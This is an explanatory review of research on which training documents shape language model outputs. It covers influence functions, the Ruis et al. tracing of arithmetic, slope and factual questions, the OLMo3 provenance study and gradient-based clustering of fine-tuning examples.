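# What language models extract from training data: procedural knowledge versus factual content

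## What procedures and facts are, and how training data changes a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities come from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers can now estimate which training documents shaped a given answer, and several studies suggest that models learn how to do a kind of task more readily than they learn particular facts. This is still a hypothesis, and there is some evidence against it.

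Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the answers of two models back to training documents. Two of their prompts show the difference between a procedure and a fact. The first is to calculate (7 - 4) * 7 step by step. The model subtracts to get 3, then multiplies by 7 to get 21. The model could have learned to do this from a web page that goes through the same steps with other numbers. The second prompt is to name the tallest mountain in the world and give its height, and the model answers Mount Everest, 29,029 feet. Pages about other mountains don't supply that figure, so Everest's own height must have been somewhere in the training data.

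### Procedures, facts and the blur between them

Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out a kind of task, including on new inputs. Factual content is particular information about particular things, such as the height of Everest or the year a library opened. The difference is that procedural knowledge transfers to new cases. Someone who can do (7 - 4) * 7 by procedure can also do (12 - 5) * 3, but knowing Everest's height doesn't help them work out K2's. A task type, such as yes/no classification, is a group of requests that call for the same kind of response whatever their subject. Ruis and colleagues count worked applications of a procedure as procedural knowledge, alongside general descriptions of it, so a document can carry procedural knowledge without explaining anything.

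A correct answer doesn't show whether a model applied a procedure or recalled facts. For example, a model could solve (7 - 4) * 7 by combining two stored facts, "7 - 4 = 3" and "3 * 7 = 21". This is plausible when the numbers are small.

The categories overlap in other places too. The formula for the slope of a line, (y₂ - y₁) / (x₂ - x₁), is a procedure, but a student can also memorise it from a textbook as a fact about a procedure. "Answer the trivia question in a word or two" is a task type, yet every example of it contains a fact. Rosser (2026) grouped fine-tuning examples by the weight changes they cause in *Gradient Atoms*, and the most tightly knit group was short factual question answering.

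Arithmetic is the hardest case to classify as procedure or fact. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They removed the weight components in three layers that mattered least, on average, to its predictions on ordinary text. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 percent on factual questions that came with a source text, and 74 to 86 percent on closed-book recall (answering from the weights alone). On arithmetic-heavy maths, it kept only 66 to 74 percent. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

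The model could still plan a solution but could no longer add correctly, so addition, a textbook example of a procedure, failed in much the way that factual recall does. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its sums or whether exact calculation relies on narrowly used parts of the weights.

The term "procedural data" can also mislead, because *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the output of simple algorithms, such as strings of balanced brackets, a list of numbers followed by the same list sorted, or the successive states of a cellular automaton (a row of cells that a fixed rule updates). These strings contain no facts about the world. A web page that shows how to calculate the slope of a line contains procedural knowledge in the sense of Ruis and colleagues, but Jiang and colleagues would classify it as "semantic data",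 together with ordinary prose and code.

### How training changes the weights

Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts, and this measure is the loss. For a text made of the tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

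The loss is the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The formula treats the 21 at the end of a calculation the same way as the 29,029 in a sentence about Everest, because it doesn't distinguish between tokens in procedures and tokens in facts. If models learn procedures more readily than facts, or the reverse, the reason must therefore lie in the data or in the network.

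The gradient of the loss on a training example is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together, the numbers give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this with other examples, usually adding or averaging the gradients of a batch at each step. Two documents with similar gradients push the weights in similar directions, even if their subjects are unrelated.

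During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a much smaller dataset, often instructions paired with good responses. Both stages use the same loss, though in fine-tuning developers often compute it only on the response tokens.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so much fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix. The product of the thin matrices has the same shape as the original matrix and is added to it. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, where rank is the narrow dimension of the thin matrices, the two thin matrices have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights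 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. Rosser's adapter, the full set of thin matrices for a model with four billion weights, had 2.2 million.

If a model in an experiment fails to absorb facts through a small adapter, the adapter might be the reason. Its position matters as well as its size. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters placed only on the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens, do worse than others even with the same number of trainable weights.

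### A toy example with shared and private directions

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100 questions, each asking when a different library opened, and each with a bare year as its answer. Let the gradient of example i be the sum of two parts of equal length, s + pᵢ. The direction s belongs to the task: recognise the question, reply with a year and nothing else. The direction pᵢ is private to example i and holds the opening year of that one library. Adding up the gradients over one pass through the data gives

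$$100\,s + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{100}$$

Training has pushed the weights 100 times along the shared direction and once along each private one. On a question about a library in the training set, the loss falls by 101 units, 100 from the shared direction and one from the private direction for that library's opening year. The loss still falls by 100 units on a question about a library that the training set never mentioned. The model has learned to answer in the right form about any library but has barely begun to learn when any of them opened.

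The idea comes from *Coherent Gradients*, in which Chatterjee (2020) asked why neural networks generalise even though they can memorise random data. The paper gives an example of two training items whose gradients have one direction in common, so the sum of the gradients contains that direction twice. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues have since proposed shared gradients as a mechanism of generalisation in language models.

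The toy case makes strong assumptions. All the pushes are equally large, and the private directions are at right angles to one another and to the shared one, so learning one library's year neither helps nor disturbs the rest. The gradients also stay the same throughout the pass, whereas real gradients change. Once the model answers with a year every time, the examples stop pushing it to do so, and what remains of their gradients is mostly private. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) makes this objection to the general argument, saying that the argument holds only at the very beginning of training, while the network still gets most examples wrong.

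Both phases appear in Chatterjee's experiment. A small network trained on images of handwritten digits, some with shuffled labels, fitted the correctly labelled images sooner than the mislabelled ones. After about 170 passes it had also learned the private content, fitting every image even in the version where Chatterjee had shuffled all the labels.

A deeper limitation is that nothing in the toy model depends on s being a procedure. The result depends only on how many examples push along each direction. A fact that appears in 100 documents would also get 100 pushes, and the height of Everest appears in far more than that. A procedure that appears once would get one push, the same as the opening year of an obscure library. So the toy model gives a reason to expect the claim to hold wherever procedures recur more often than individual facts, but it isn't evidence that real gradients divide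 up this way.

### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

Training data attribution means estimating which training examples are responsible for a model's output. The direct way is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare it with the original. This takes a full training run for each document, so researchers instead estimate the effect of removing it with an influence function. The query is the output they want to trace, together with its prompt.

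The derivation is short. Imagine that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. Now give one document d slightly more weight, by an amount ε. The gradient at the old minimum becomes ε times the gradient of d, which isn't zero, so the minimum must have moved. To say how far, one needs to know how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The Hessian, H, is the table of those rates, with one entry for every pair of weights. The weights move by -ε H⁻¹ g_d, where g_d is the loss gradient of the document, and multiplying that by the loss gradient of the query, g_q, gives the change in the query's loss. Leaving out ε and choosing the sign so that helpful documents score above zero, the influence of d on the query q is

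$$I(d, q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_d$$

The document gradient gives the direction in which extra weight on the document would push the model. The query gradient picks out the changes to the weights that would make the completion more or less likely. If the two have nothing in common, the score is near zero. (Some papers put a minus sign in front. Grosse and colleagues do, because they differentiate the log-probability of the completion, which is its loss with the sign reversed, and the scores come out the same.)

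The inverse Hessian corrects for curvature. Where the loss curves steeply, a push of a given size doesn't move the weights far, because even a small movement brings the gradient back to zero. The same push moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat. In the library example, suppose that each question curves the loss equally along its two directions, one shared and one private, and nowhere else. Averaged over the 100 questions, the shared direction is then 100 times as steep as any private one, so the inverse Hessian shrinks a push along it 100 times as much. An influence score therefore gives extra weight to what is peculiar to a document, rather than simply counting common pushes. Merullo and colleagues relied on the same contrast when they edited their model. They kept the components with high average curvature, reasoning that many inputs share them, and cut the flat ones.

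H is hard to invert because it is so large. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) reports that inverting it for a model with m weights requires storage of order m² and operations of order m³. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, gets around this with two simplifications. It first treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of the Hessian per weight matrix. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix above, that block still has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC then assumes that the signals entering a layer are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. This lets it replace the block with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one for the signals and one for the gradients, which a computer can easily invert. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected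 version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influences for models with up to 52 billion weights. They still had to compute a gradient for every candidate document. Doing that for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining did, so studies of this kind search only a sample.

The derivation's assumptions also don't hold for real models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian can have flat or downward-curving directions, which make its inverse meaningless. Grosse and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version that never curves downward, and add a small constant to keep it invertible. With these changes, the score instead approximates the effect of a little more training on the document, under a penalty that keeps the weights and outputs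 near their current values. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) add that even the exact effect of removing one document is a doubtful target, since it varies with the randomness of retraining and can miss the effect documents have as a group. The second problem is serious for procedures, because if 100 documents teach the same method, removing any one may change almost nothing, even though together they taught the model that method.

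Researchers often compare influence functions with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and never looks at the model. Rare words count for more. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues used, a document's score is in effect the sum, over the shared words, of

$$\log\left(\frac{C - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

where C is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word like "Everest" that occurs in 100 of them adds 9.2, and a word like "the" that occurs in 990,000 adds 0.01. That suits a search for pages that mention Everest's height. It suits a search for procedures much less well, because a page that works through other numbers may have hardly a word in common with the query. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used the formula to narrow the corpus to 10,000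 candidates before computing influences, and they warn that such a filter hides documents whose connection to the query is abstract.

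## Tracing answers back to pretraining documents

If a model solves (7 - 4) * 7 by recalling stored results, its answer should depend on documents that contain those results, and the answer to a question with different numbers should depend on different documents. If the model applies a procedure instead, the same documents should influence its answers to many such questions, whatever the numbers. Ruis and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used influence functions to see which pattern appears. For comparison, they also traced factual questions, which a model can only answer by recall. Ruis, the first author, expected to find that the models recalled the steps of their calculations, but came to believe that they applied a procedure instead.

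### Two models and five million documents

The two models, from Cohere's Command R series, have 7 and 35 billion weights and share the same pretraining data. Each answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. Half of the 7B model's reasoning questions were two-step sums like the one above, and half of the 35B model's were equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The other 20 reasoning questions were the same for both models and were about finding the slope of the line through two given points.

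Ruis and colleagues wanted tasks the models could already do, so they kept those on which a model correctly answered at least 80 percent of a larger set of 100 questions. This required easy questions, so the sums used numbers up to 20, x was always positive, and no answer was a fraction. The factual questions ranged from the capital of Belgium to the year the Beinecke Library opened, and each model got 20 of them right and 20 wrong.

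Scoring the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so Ruis and colleagues sampled six documents from every training batch. This gave them five million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They took the document gradients and the curvature from the base models, but the answers and their gradients from fine-tuned versions, which follow instructions much better. Combining the two requires a simplifying assumption about curvature during fine-tuning and leaves out the influence of the fine-tuning data.

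A worked solution is much longer than a one-line factual answer, so their raw scores aren't comparable. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the information content of the completion, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. For example, a completion with a probability of 0.1 contains 2.3 nats. If including a document in training would raise its log-probability by 0.023, the document scores 0.01 per nat.

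### The same documents for different numbers

For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all five million documents. A high correlation means that documents that help or hurt on one question tend to do the same on the other. Two slope questions correlated at 0.89 in the 35B model, although one used the points (94, 62) and (95, 19), with the answer -43, and the other used (90, 20) and (94, 64), with the answer 11. In the 7B model, slope questions correlated at 0.32 on average and factual questions at 0.06. The average for factual questions in the 35B model was 0.03.

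Slope questions also look alike, while factual questions mostly don't. To separate how a question looks from what answering it requires, Ruis and colleagues wrote 20 control questions for each model. In one, they told the model that the slope of a line is -22 and then asked for the slope. In another, they described a planet called Zog whose tallest mountain, Wirtu, is 29,029 feet tall, and asked for the mountain's name and height. In both cases, the model could copy the answer from the prompt. The slope control correlated with the real slope questions at only 0.05 on average.

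Some control questions did correlate with each other. "There are 21 kids in the bus. How many kids are in the bus?" and a similar question about 132 marbles in a jar had a correlation of 0.38, though neither needs calculation. A moderate correlation is therefore weak evidence of a shared procedure. Ruis and colleagues used a stricter test. They found the highest correlation between a group's questions and questions of other kinds, then counted how many pairs within the group exceeded it.

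| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Factual | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Factual | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarity explains most of the correlation among the linear equation questions, and they connect this to the 35B model being less reliable at solving them. The evidence for a shared procedure therefore comes from the sums and both sets of slope questions.

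Even there, layout accounts for part of the effect. Two slope questions with the same answer, -22, correlated at only 0.55, apparently because one solution had fewer line breaks. The two most correlated factual questions, at 0.63, were about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. Both begin with "what," and the model answered both in a short sentence with the key word in quotation marks, but they have nothing else in common.

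The influence formula explains why layout matters so much. Let C be the covariance matrix of the document gradients in the sample. The covariance between the scores for question a and the scores for question b is then

$$g_a^{\top} H^{-1} C\, H^{-1} g_b$$

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. H and C are the same for every pair of questions, so what makes one pair correlate more than another is how similar the gradients of the two completions are. Two solutions with the same wording and different numbers have most of their tokens in common, and much of their gradients with them. The correlation therefore shows that the same changes to the weights would help with both questions. It can't show whether those changes concern the arithmetic or the way of setting it out, much as the shared direction in the library example included replying with a bare year. For that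 one has to read the documents.

Ruis and colleagues also found no sign that documents useful for one mathematical task, such as calculating slopes, are useful for another, such as solving linear equations. A document's influence also depends on the model. On the 36 questions that both models answered, the 7B and 35B scores had an average correlation of 0.02. The highest correlation was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues connect this with the finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on documents with a more abstract relation to the query.

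### Where the answers turn up

If the models recall the steps of a calculation, documents with the results of those steps should rank high. For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents, the top 0.01 percent of the sample, for the answer. They looked for keywords in the first 100 and had a larger model, Command R+, read all 500, then checked the hits by hand. They used a looser standard for the reasoning questions, also counting an answer as found if the results of its steps appeared in separate documents.

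Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 documents for 11 of the 20 factual questions that the 7B model answered correctly (55 percent) and 6 of the 20 that the 35B model answered correctly (30 percent). For the questions that the models got wrong, they found the right answer only once per model. Among correctly answered reasoning questions, they found the answer for two with the 7B model (7.4 percent) and none with the 35B model. The gap between the models on factual questions is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because only 16 of the 40 questions were the same and the 35B model's questions were more obscure.

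The Everest question is an example of recall. Its top-ranked document is a list of trivia questions that includes the highest mountain in the world and its height, and the documents ranked fourth, sixth and seventh also contain the answer. The answer also appears in a Portuguese news story about a 19-year-old climber. For the question about housefly larvae, the sixth-ranked document is a pest-control company's page about house flies that mentions maggots. That page isn't in the top ten for any other question.

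The pattern is different for arithmetic documents, even those that contain an answer. For (5 - 3) * 12, a worksheet on the order of operations ranks second, and one of its exercises requires 5 - 3 = 2. But the same worksheet is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 problems, so its high rank probably has little to do with that subtraction.

Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample to check whether it contained answers to the reasoning questions. They found 43 documents with the result of at least one step in the 7B model's reasoning questions, but only 9 were in the top 0.02 percent. They found 73 documents with the full answer to one of its factual questions, and 35 of these were in the top 0.02 percent. They also found both steps of one more sum, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of five million, so the model had apparently been trained on the results of that calculation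 without using them.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small sums. Ruis and colleagues found results of steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 sums, but only three such results for all the slope questions and linear equations. For the 35B model, they found only seven documents with the result of a step and no full answers, and four of the seven ranked in the top 0.02 percent. A search that finds so few stored results can't show that the model didn't use them, so this part of the case against recall is good for sums but weak for the other two tasks.

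### What the influential documents contain

The slope questions provide the most direct evidence of a procedure. Ruis and colleagues searched each question's top 100 documents for ones that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. They found at least one for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. In total they found 20 different documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations, and many came up for several questions.

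One document is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them, calculating (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1) along the way. Another is a multiple-choice exam question whose correct option is the same formula. Neither contains the points from the questions. One would expect to find documents like these if a model had learned to calculate slopes from descriptions and examples of the method. They also provide evidence that the correlations don't, since a JavaScript function looks nothing like a solution in English prose.

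Command R+ labelled the relation between each question and its top 500 documents. For the 7B model's 20 arithmetic questions (10,000 question-document pairs), it chose "similar arithmetic operations on other numbers" 4,691 times. For the slope questions, it found similar arithmetic on similar numbers in almost three quarters of the pairs. For the linear equations, the most common label was mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them. It was applied 13,434 times (it could apply more than once to a pair), compared with 2,415 for mathematics that does solve one. This agrees with the weak correlations for that task, since documents with unsolved equations resemble the question but don't demonstrate the procedure.

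Ruis and colleagues also compared the sources of the influential documents with the make-up of the pretraining data. For the 7B model, StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, was 50 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the pretraining data. For the 35B model, it was 62 times as common. For reasoning questions, other code was about twice as common between ranks 5,000 and 50,000 as expected from its share of the pretraining data, while for factual questions it was half as common as expected. Among the top 50 documents for factual questions, Wikipedia was five to six times as common as expected.

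The rankings don't establish that StackExchange teaches models to reason. The same sources are just as over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that make the correct steps less likely, and Ruis and colleagues don't know what separates helpful code from harmful code. StackExchange and code are also over-represented for the control questions, which need no reasoning, so part of their influence must come from something else, perhaps the question-and-answer form. The influence of arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, does shrink in the reasoning controls, as does Wikipedia's in the factual controls. These two are therefore more likely to be sources of what their questions require.

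### How much depends on each document

A single document usually mattered less for reasoning than for facts. At any point in the rankings, the total influence per nat was lower for most reasoning questions than for most factual ones, and it varied less between questions. The difference was larger in the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models reason from a broad set of documents. A fact depends on a few specific documents, and whether the sample includes them is partly luck.

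The control questions also had much higher and more variable influence than the reasoning questions, even controls like the one about planet Zog, where the model only has to copy a name and a number from the prompt. High influence per document therefore isn't a reliable sign of recall. Worked solutions differ from several kinds of short answer on this measure, and a need for recall is only one possible reason.

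Another result runs against what one would naturally predict. If a fact depends on a few specific documents and a procedure on many, influence should be more concentrated at the top of the ranking for facts. Ruis and colleagues found slightly more concentration for reasoning. In the top 500, influence falls with rank r roughly as a power law,

$$\text{influence}(r) \propto r^{\alpha}$$

and a more negative α means a steeper fall. For questions that the 35B model answered correctly, α averaged -0.36 for reasoning and -0.32 for facts. On those curves the 500th document has about 11 percent of the top document's influence in the case of reasoning and 14 percent in the case of facts. The difference is small but statistically significant. In the 7B model it was smaller still, and it vanished for questions that the model got wrong.

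Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need a broad set of documents for a fact because it has to see the fact many times to memorise it. In support, they note that the answer to a factual question often appears in several of the top 500 documents for that question. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If recall is compatible with both concentrated and spread-out influence, the shape of the curve can't show whether a model is recalling a fact or applying a procedure.

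The other possible explanation is noise. Influence functions are known to return unrelated documents with unusually large gradients. The steepest curve belonged to a slope question whose top document was a web page about a lunar eclipse seen from Kiribati in 1946. Ruis and colleagues saw more of these unrelated documents with the 35B model, but they doubt that noise explains the difference, since it should affect factual questions just as much.

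### Removing documents and training again

All of these results depend on influence scores identifying data that matter. The scores estimate changes in the probability of a completion, but users care whether the answer is right. To test whether the scores also relate to accuracy, Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring examples from fine-tuning sets and trained again.

In one experiment they fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a set of reading comprehension questions that often require counting, addition or subtraction. They calculated which examples had the most influence on 50 test questions, removed these and fine-tuned the original model again, five times for each setting. Accuracy was 38 percent after they removed the 2,000 most influential examples, 57 percent after they removed 2,000 at random, and 43 percent after they removed 2,000 chosen by TracIn, a simpler method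 that in this setting compares gradients without correcting for curvature.

Ruis and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Accuracy was 74 percent after removing the 2,500 most influential examples, compared with 81 percent after removing a random 2,500 and 79 percent after removing the 2,500 selected by TracIn. The results varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to overfitting.

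So the scores find examples that accuracy depends on, and the large gap between influence and random removal on DROP is hard to explain otherwise. The advantage over TracIn is modest, and TracIn did slightly better when 1,000 DROP examples were removed. The tests also differed greatly from the main experiment. Each example in a fine-tuning set of 8,000 has far more weight than a document has in pretraining, and both datasets supply a passage to read, so neither tests closed-book recall. Ruis and colleagues would like to run the same test on part of the pretraining data of a 7B model, but say that it would take an extremely large amount of compute.

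### What the sample and the method can miss

The most serious objection is that the 35B and 7B models might depend for reasoning on documents so rare that the 2.5 billion tokens Ruis and colleagues scored contain almost none of them. The documents that were ranked for reasoning questions would then be relatively unimportant, which would also explain why influence per document was so low. If the whole corpus were scored, documents containing the results of calculations might rank highest after all.

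A sample favours common material. If it contained one in every thousand pretraining documents, a method demonstrated in 100,000 documents would appear about 100 times. A particular calculation found in only ten documents would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all.

Ruis and colleagues raise this objection themselves but think it is probably wrong. They argue that the top documents are clearly relevant to the reasoning questions, and that the sample does contain the results of many steps, but these don't rank high. They also cite the strong correlations between questions on the same task, and the control questions, for which the findings mostly don't hold. They find it implausible that a model would rely on rare documents for something as basic as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

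This reply is convincing for the sums. Results like 5 + 4 = 9 are common, and Ruis and colleagues found that one in a forum post about a number puzzle, which ranked only 2,140th for the question that needed it. The reply is weaker for slopes, because the sample contained so few results that the model could have recalled. The top-ranked slope code shows that documents with the method have some influence, but not that they have more than the missing documents would. The correlations don't help either, because they reflect how similar the questions' gradients are, and adding a handful of rare documents to a sample of five million would hardly change them.

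The method also leaves out attention. EK-FAC isn't properly defined for it, so Ruis and colleagues scored only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's position separately, and treated attention as fixed. But a model needs attention to carry the 94 and the 62 from the question into its calculation. Ruis and colleagues note that the particular numbers in a question seemed to have little effect on the correlations, and they suggest that attention might determine the numbers. If so, the scores show least about them, even though they are the tokens on which recall and calculation would differ.

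The questions cover only three kinds of school mathematics, with easy numbers, and Ruis and colleagues say others should test different types of reasoning. They conclude only that models can, in principle, produce a chain of reasoning by combining what they learned from documents that use related procedures. They don't deny that reasoning is often brittle, or that it depends on how common similar problems are in the training data, and they expect models to memorise answers that appear there often enough.

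### Social and scientific reasoning in an open corpus

The Command R models' pretraining data is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the tracing on the same documents. The OLMo models are better suited to this work because their developers publish the training data. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the latest generation and its pretraining data, a six-trillion-token mix called Dolma 3.

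Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, traced the abilities of OLMo3-7B back to this corpus. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper under a new title, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They considered the influence scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they looked at kinds of document instead. Automatic classifiers assigned each web page one of 24 topics, such as literature or software development, and one of 24 formats, such as documentation or customer support, which makes 576 bins. The researchers drew up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.7 million in all, and averaged the influence within each bin. They computed influence with TrackStar, which compresses the gradients before comparing them. Chang and colleagues (2025) developed this method for large corpora in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing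 for Large Language Model Pretraining*.

They applied this to four multiple-choice benchmarks. They class two as reasoning benchmarks, SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge, which covers science. The other two, which they class as knowledge benchmarks, are the social science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) parts of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. This gives each benchmark a profile of 576 numbers that shows which kinds of document help with it and which hinder.

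ARC-Challenge, which tests science reasoning, has a profile closer to those of the two knowledge benchmarks than to that of SocialIQA. If reasoning and factual recall drew on different parts of the corpus, it should resemble SocialIQA instead. On the study's project page, Matlin and colleagues give a correlation of only 0.22 between ARC-Challenge and SocialIQA, while ARC-Challenge and the two knowledge benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86 (one figure caption in the first version of the paper has 0.53 as the lower end). Documentation helps with all three, whereas SocialIQA benefits from customer support pages, question-and-answer forums and literature. The division in this corpus is therefore between social situations and everything else.

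This is evidence against a clean split between procedure and fact, but its strength depends on what ARC-Challenge measures. A science question can require both a fact and an inference. ARC-Challenge is also multiple choice, whereas Ruis and colleagues traced solutions that the models had written out step by step. Models don't necessarily use procedural knowledge on a benchmark just because it is labeled "reasoning". The three similar benchmarks may also have similar profiles because all three are written like exams.

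The classifiers are designed for web pages, so Matlin and colleagues left the collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles unsorted and didn't sample them. Ruis and colleagues had found code, mathematics and arXiv papers over-represented in their rankings for reasoning, and Wikipedia over-represented for facts. If procedures and facts separate anywhere in a pretraining corpus, it might well be in these sources. Sampling the bins equally also gives unusual kinds of page more weight than they have in training, where the largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest.

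One result does separate reasoning from knowledge. Matlin and colleagues compared the influences on questions the model answered correctly with those on questions it got wrong. Of the 576 bins, customer support pages about literature had the strongest association with correct answers on both reasoning benchmarks and with wrong answers on both knowledge benchmarks. The category is odd, and a single bin is weak evidence, but the result shows that two benchmarks with similar overall profiles can still differ in which documents are associated with correct answers.

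They also compared social and scientific topics within each pair of benchmarks. The largest gap for any topic was 0.91 standard deviations between the two reasoning benchmarks and 0.63 between the two knowledge benchmarks. They suggest that the data supporting reasoning is more domain-specific than the data supporting knowledge. Ruis and colleagues similarly found no transfer between slopes and linear equations. Neither result fits the idea that a model learns a general reasoning skill from any document containing a procedure.

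To test whether the profiles reflect cause and effect, Matlin and colleagues used a small LoRA adapter for unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while preserving its other abilities as far as possible. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive summary of the study, they had the model unlearn the 200 most influential documents in a topic and, in a separate run, 1,000 random documents from the same topic. Repeating this for all 24 topics with three random seeds gave 72 comparisons per benchmark.

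On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones, although there were five times as many random documents. The extra loss was 0.20 points on the STEM part of MMLU and 0.17 on the social science part, and the confidence intervals for both include zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy by 0.26 points more than unlearning the influential ones.

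The unlearning test supports the profile of SocialIQA but gives little or no support to the other three, whose similarity counts against the split between procedure and fact. Those three profiles may still be accurate, because a model can learn the same thing from so many documents that unlearning 200 of them makes no difference. This is quite likely for exam-style science. Until a test confirms the profiles, however, their similarity is suggestive evidence at best. HCAI-Lab lists repeats of the unlearning test on Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, two other models with open training data. These could show whether the SocialIQA result holds for other corpora, but comparing worked mathematics with factual recall would need a separate study.

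## Grouping fine-tuning examples by the weight changes they cause

Influence functions score documents one at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of many documents. They also need a query, so they can only explain behaviour that someone has already noticed. Another approach needs no query. It computes how each training example would change the weights, then looks for groups of examples that would change them in similar directions. Rosser did this for a fine-tuned model in *Gradient Atoms*. The clearest groups contained examples of the same kind of task, such as correcting grammar or answering yes or no, regardless of subject.

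### Five steps from examples to atoms

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B IT, a Google model that already follows instructions, on 5,000 instructions with responses. The tasks included arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, coding, question answering and creative writing. Training changed only a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices in the model's 34 attention layers. (Query matrices help determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from, and value matrices shape that information.) The adapter has two thin matrices for each of these 68 matrices, or 136 in total.

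The first step is to compute the loss gradient of each example at the fine-tuned weights. This gives 5,000 lists, one per example, each with 2.2 million numbers, one per adapter weight.

The second step shortens and rescales the lists with EK-FAC, which supplies a set of directions for each thin matrix and the curvature along each direction. Rosser kept the 50 most steeply curved directions per matrix, 6,800 in all, and divided each example's gradient along direction k by the square root of the curvature there:

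$$\hat{g}_k = \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{\lambda_k + \epsilon}}$$

Here λₖ is the curvature and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the division, the steepest directions would dominate everything that follows. The step also has a close connection to influence functions. Multiplying the rescaled gradients of examples a and b and adding up the products gives

$$\sum_k \frac{g_{a,k}\, g_{b,k}}{\lambda_k + \epsilon}$$

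which is the influence of one example on the other, restricted to the directions that Rosser kept. So two examples end up close together if training on one would help with the other.

In the third step, Rosser scaled every list to length one and applied sparse dictionary learning. This method looks for a set of basic patterns, the atoms, from which it can rebuild each example's gradient approximately:

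$$\hat{g}_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

The dⱼ are the 500 atoms, and αᵢⱼ is the amount of atom j in example i. A penalty on these amounts makes most of them exactly zero. For instance, a request to correct the grammar in a bulleted list might need one atom for grammar and another for bullets.

The strength of the penalty affects how many examples each atom is active in. At 0.01, a typical atom was active in about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples and blended unrelated patterns. At 1.0, every amount was zero. Rosser used 0.1, which left a typical atom active in about 100 examples. With 500 atoms, that is roughly ten active atoms per example.

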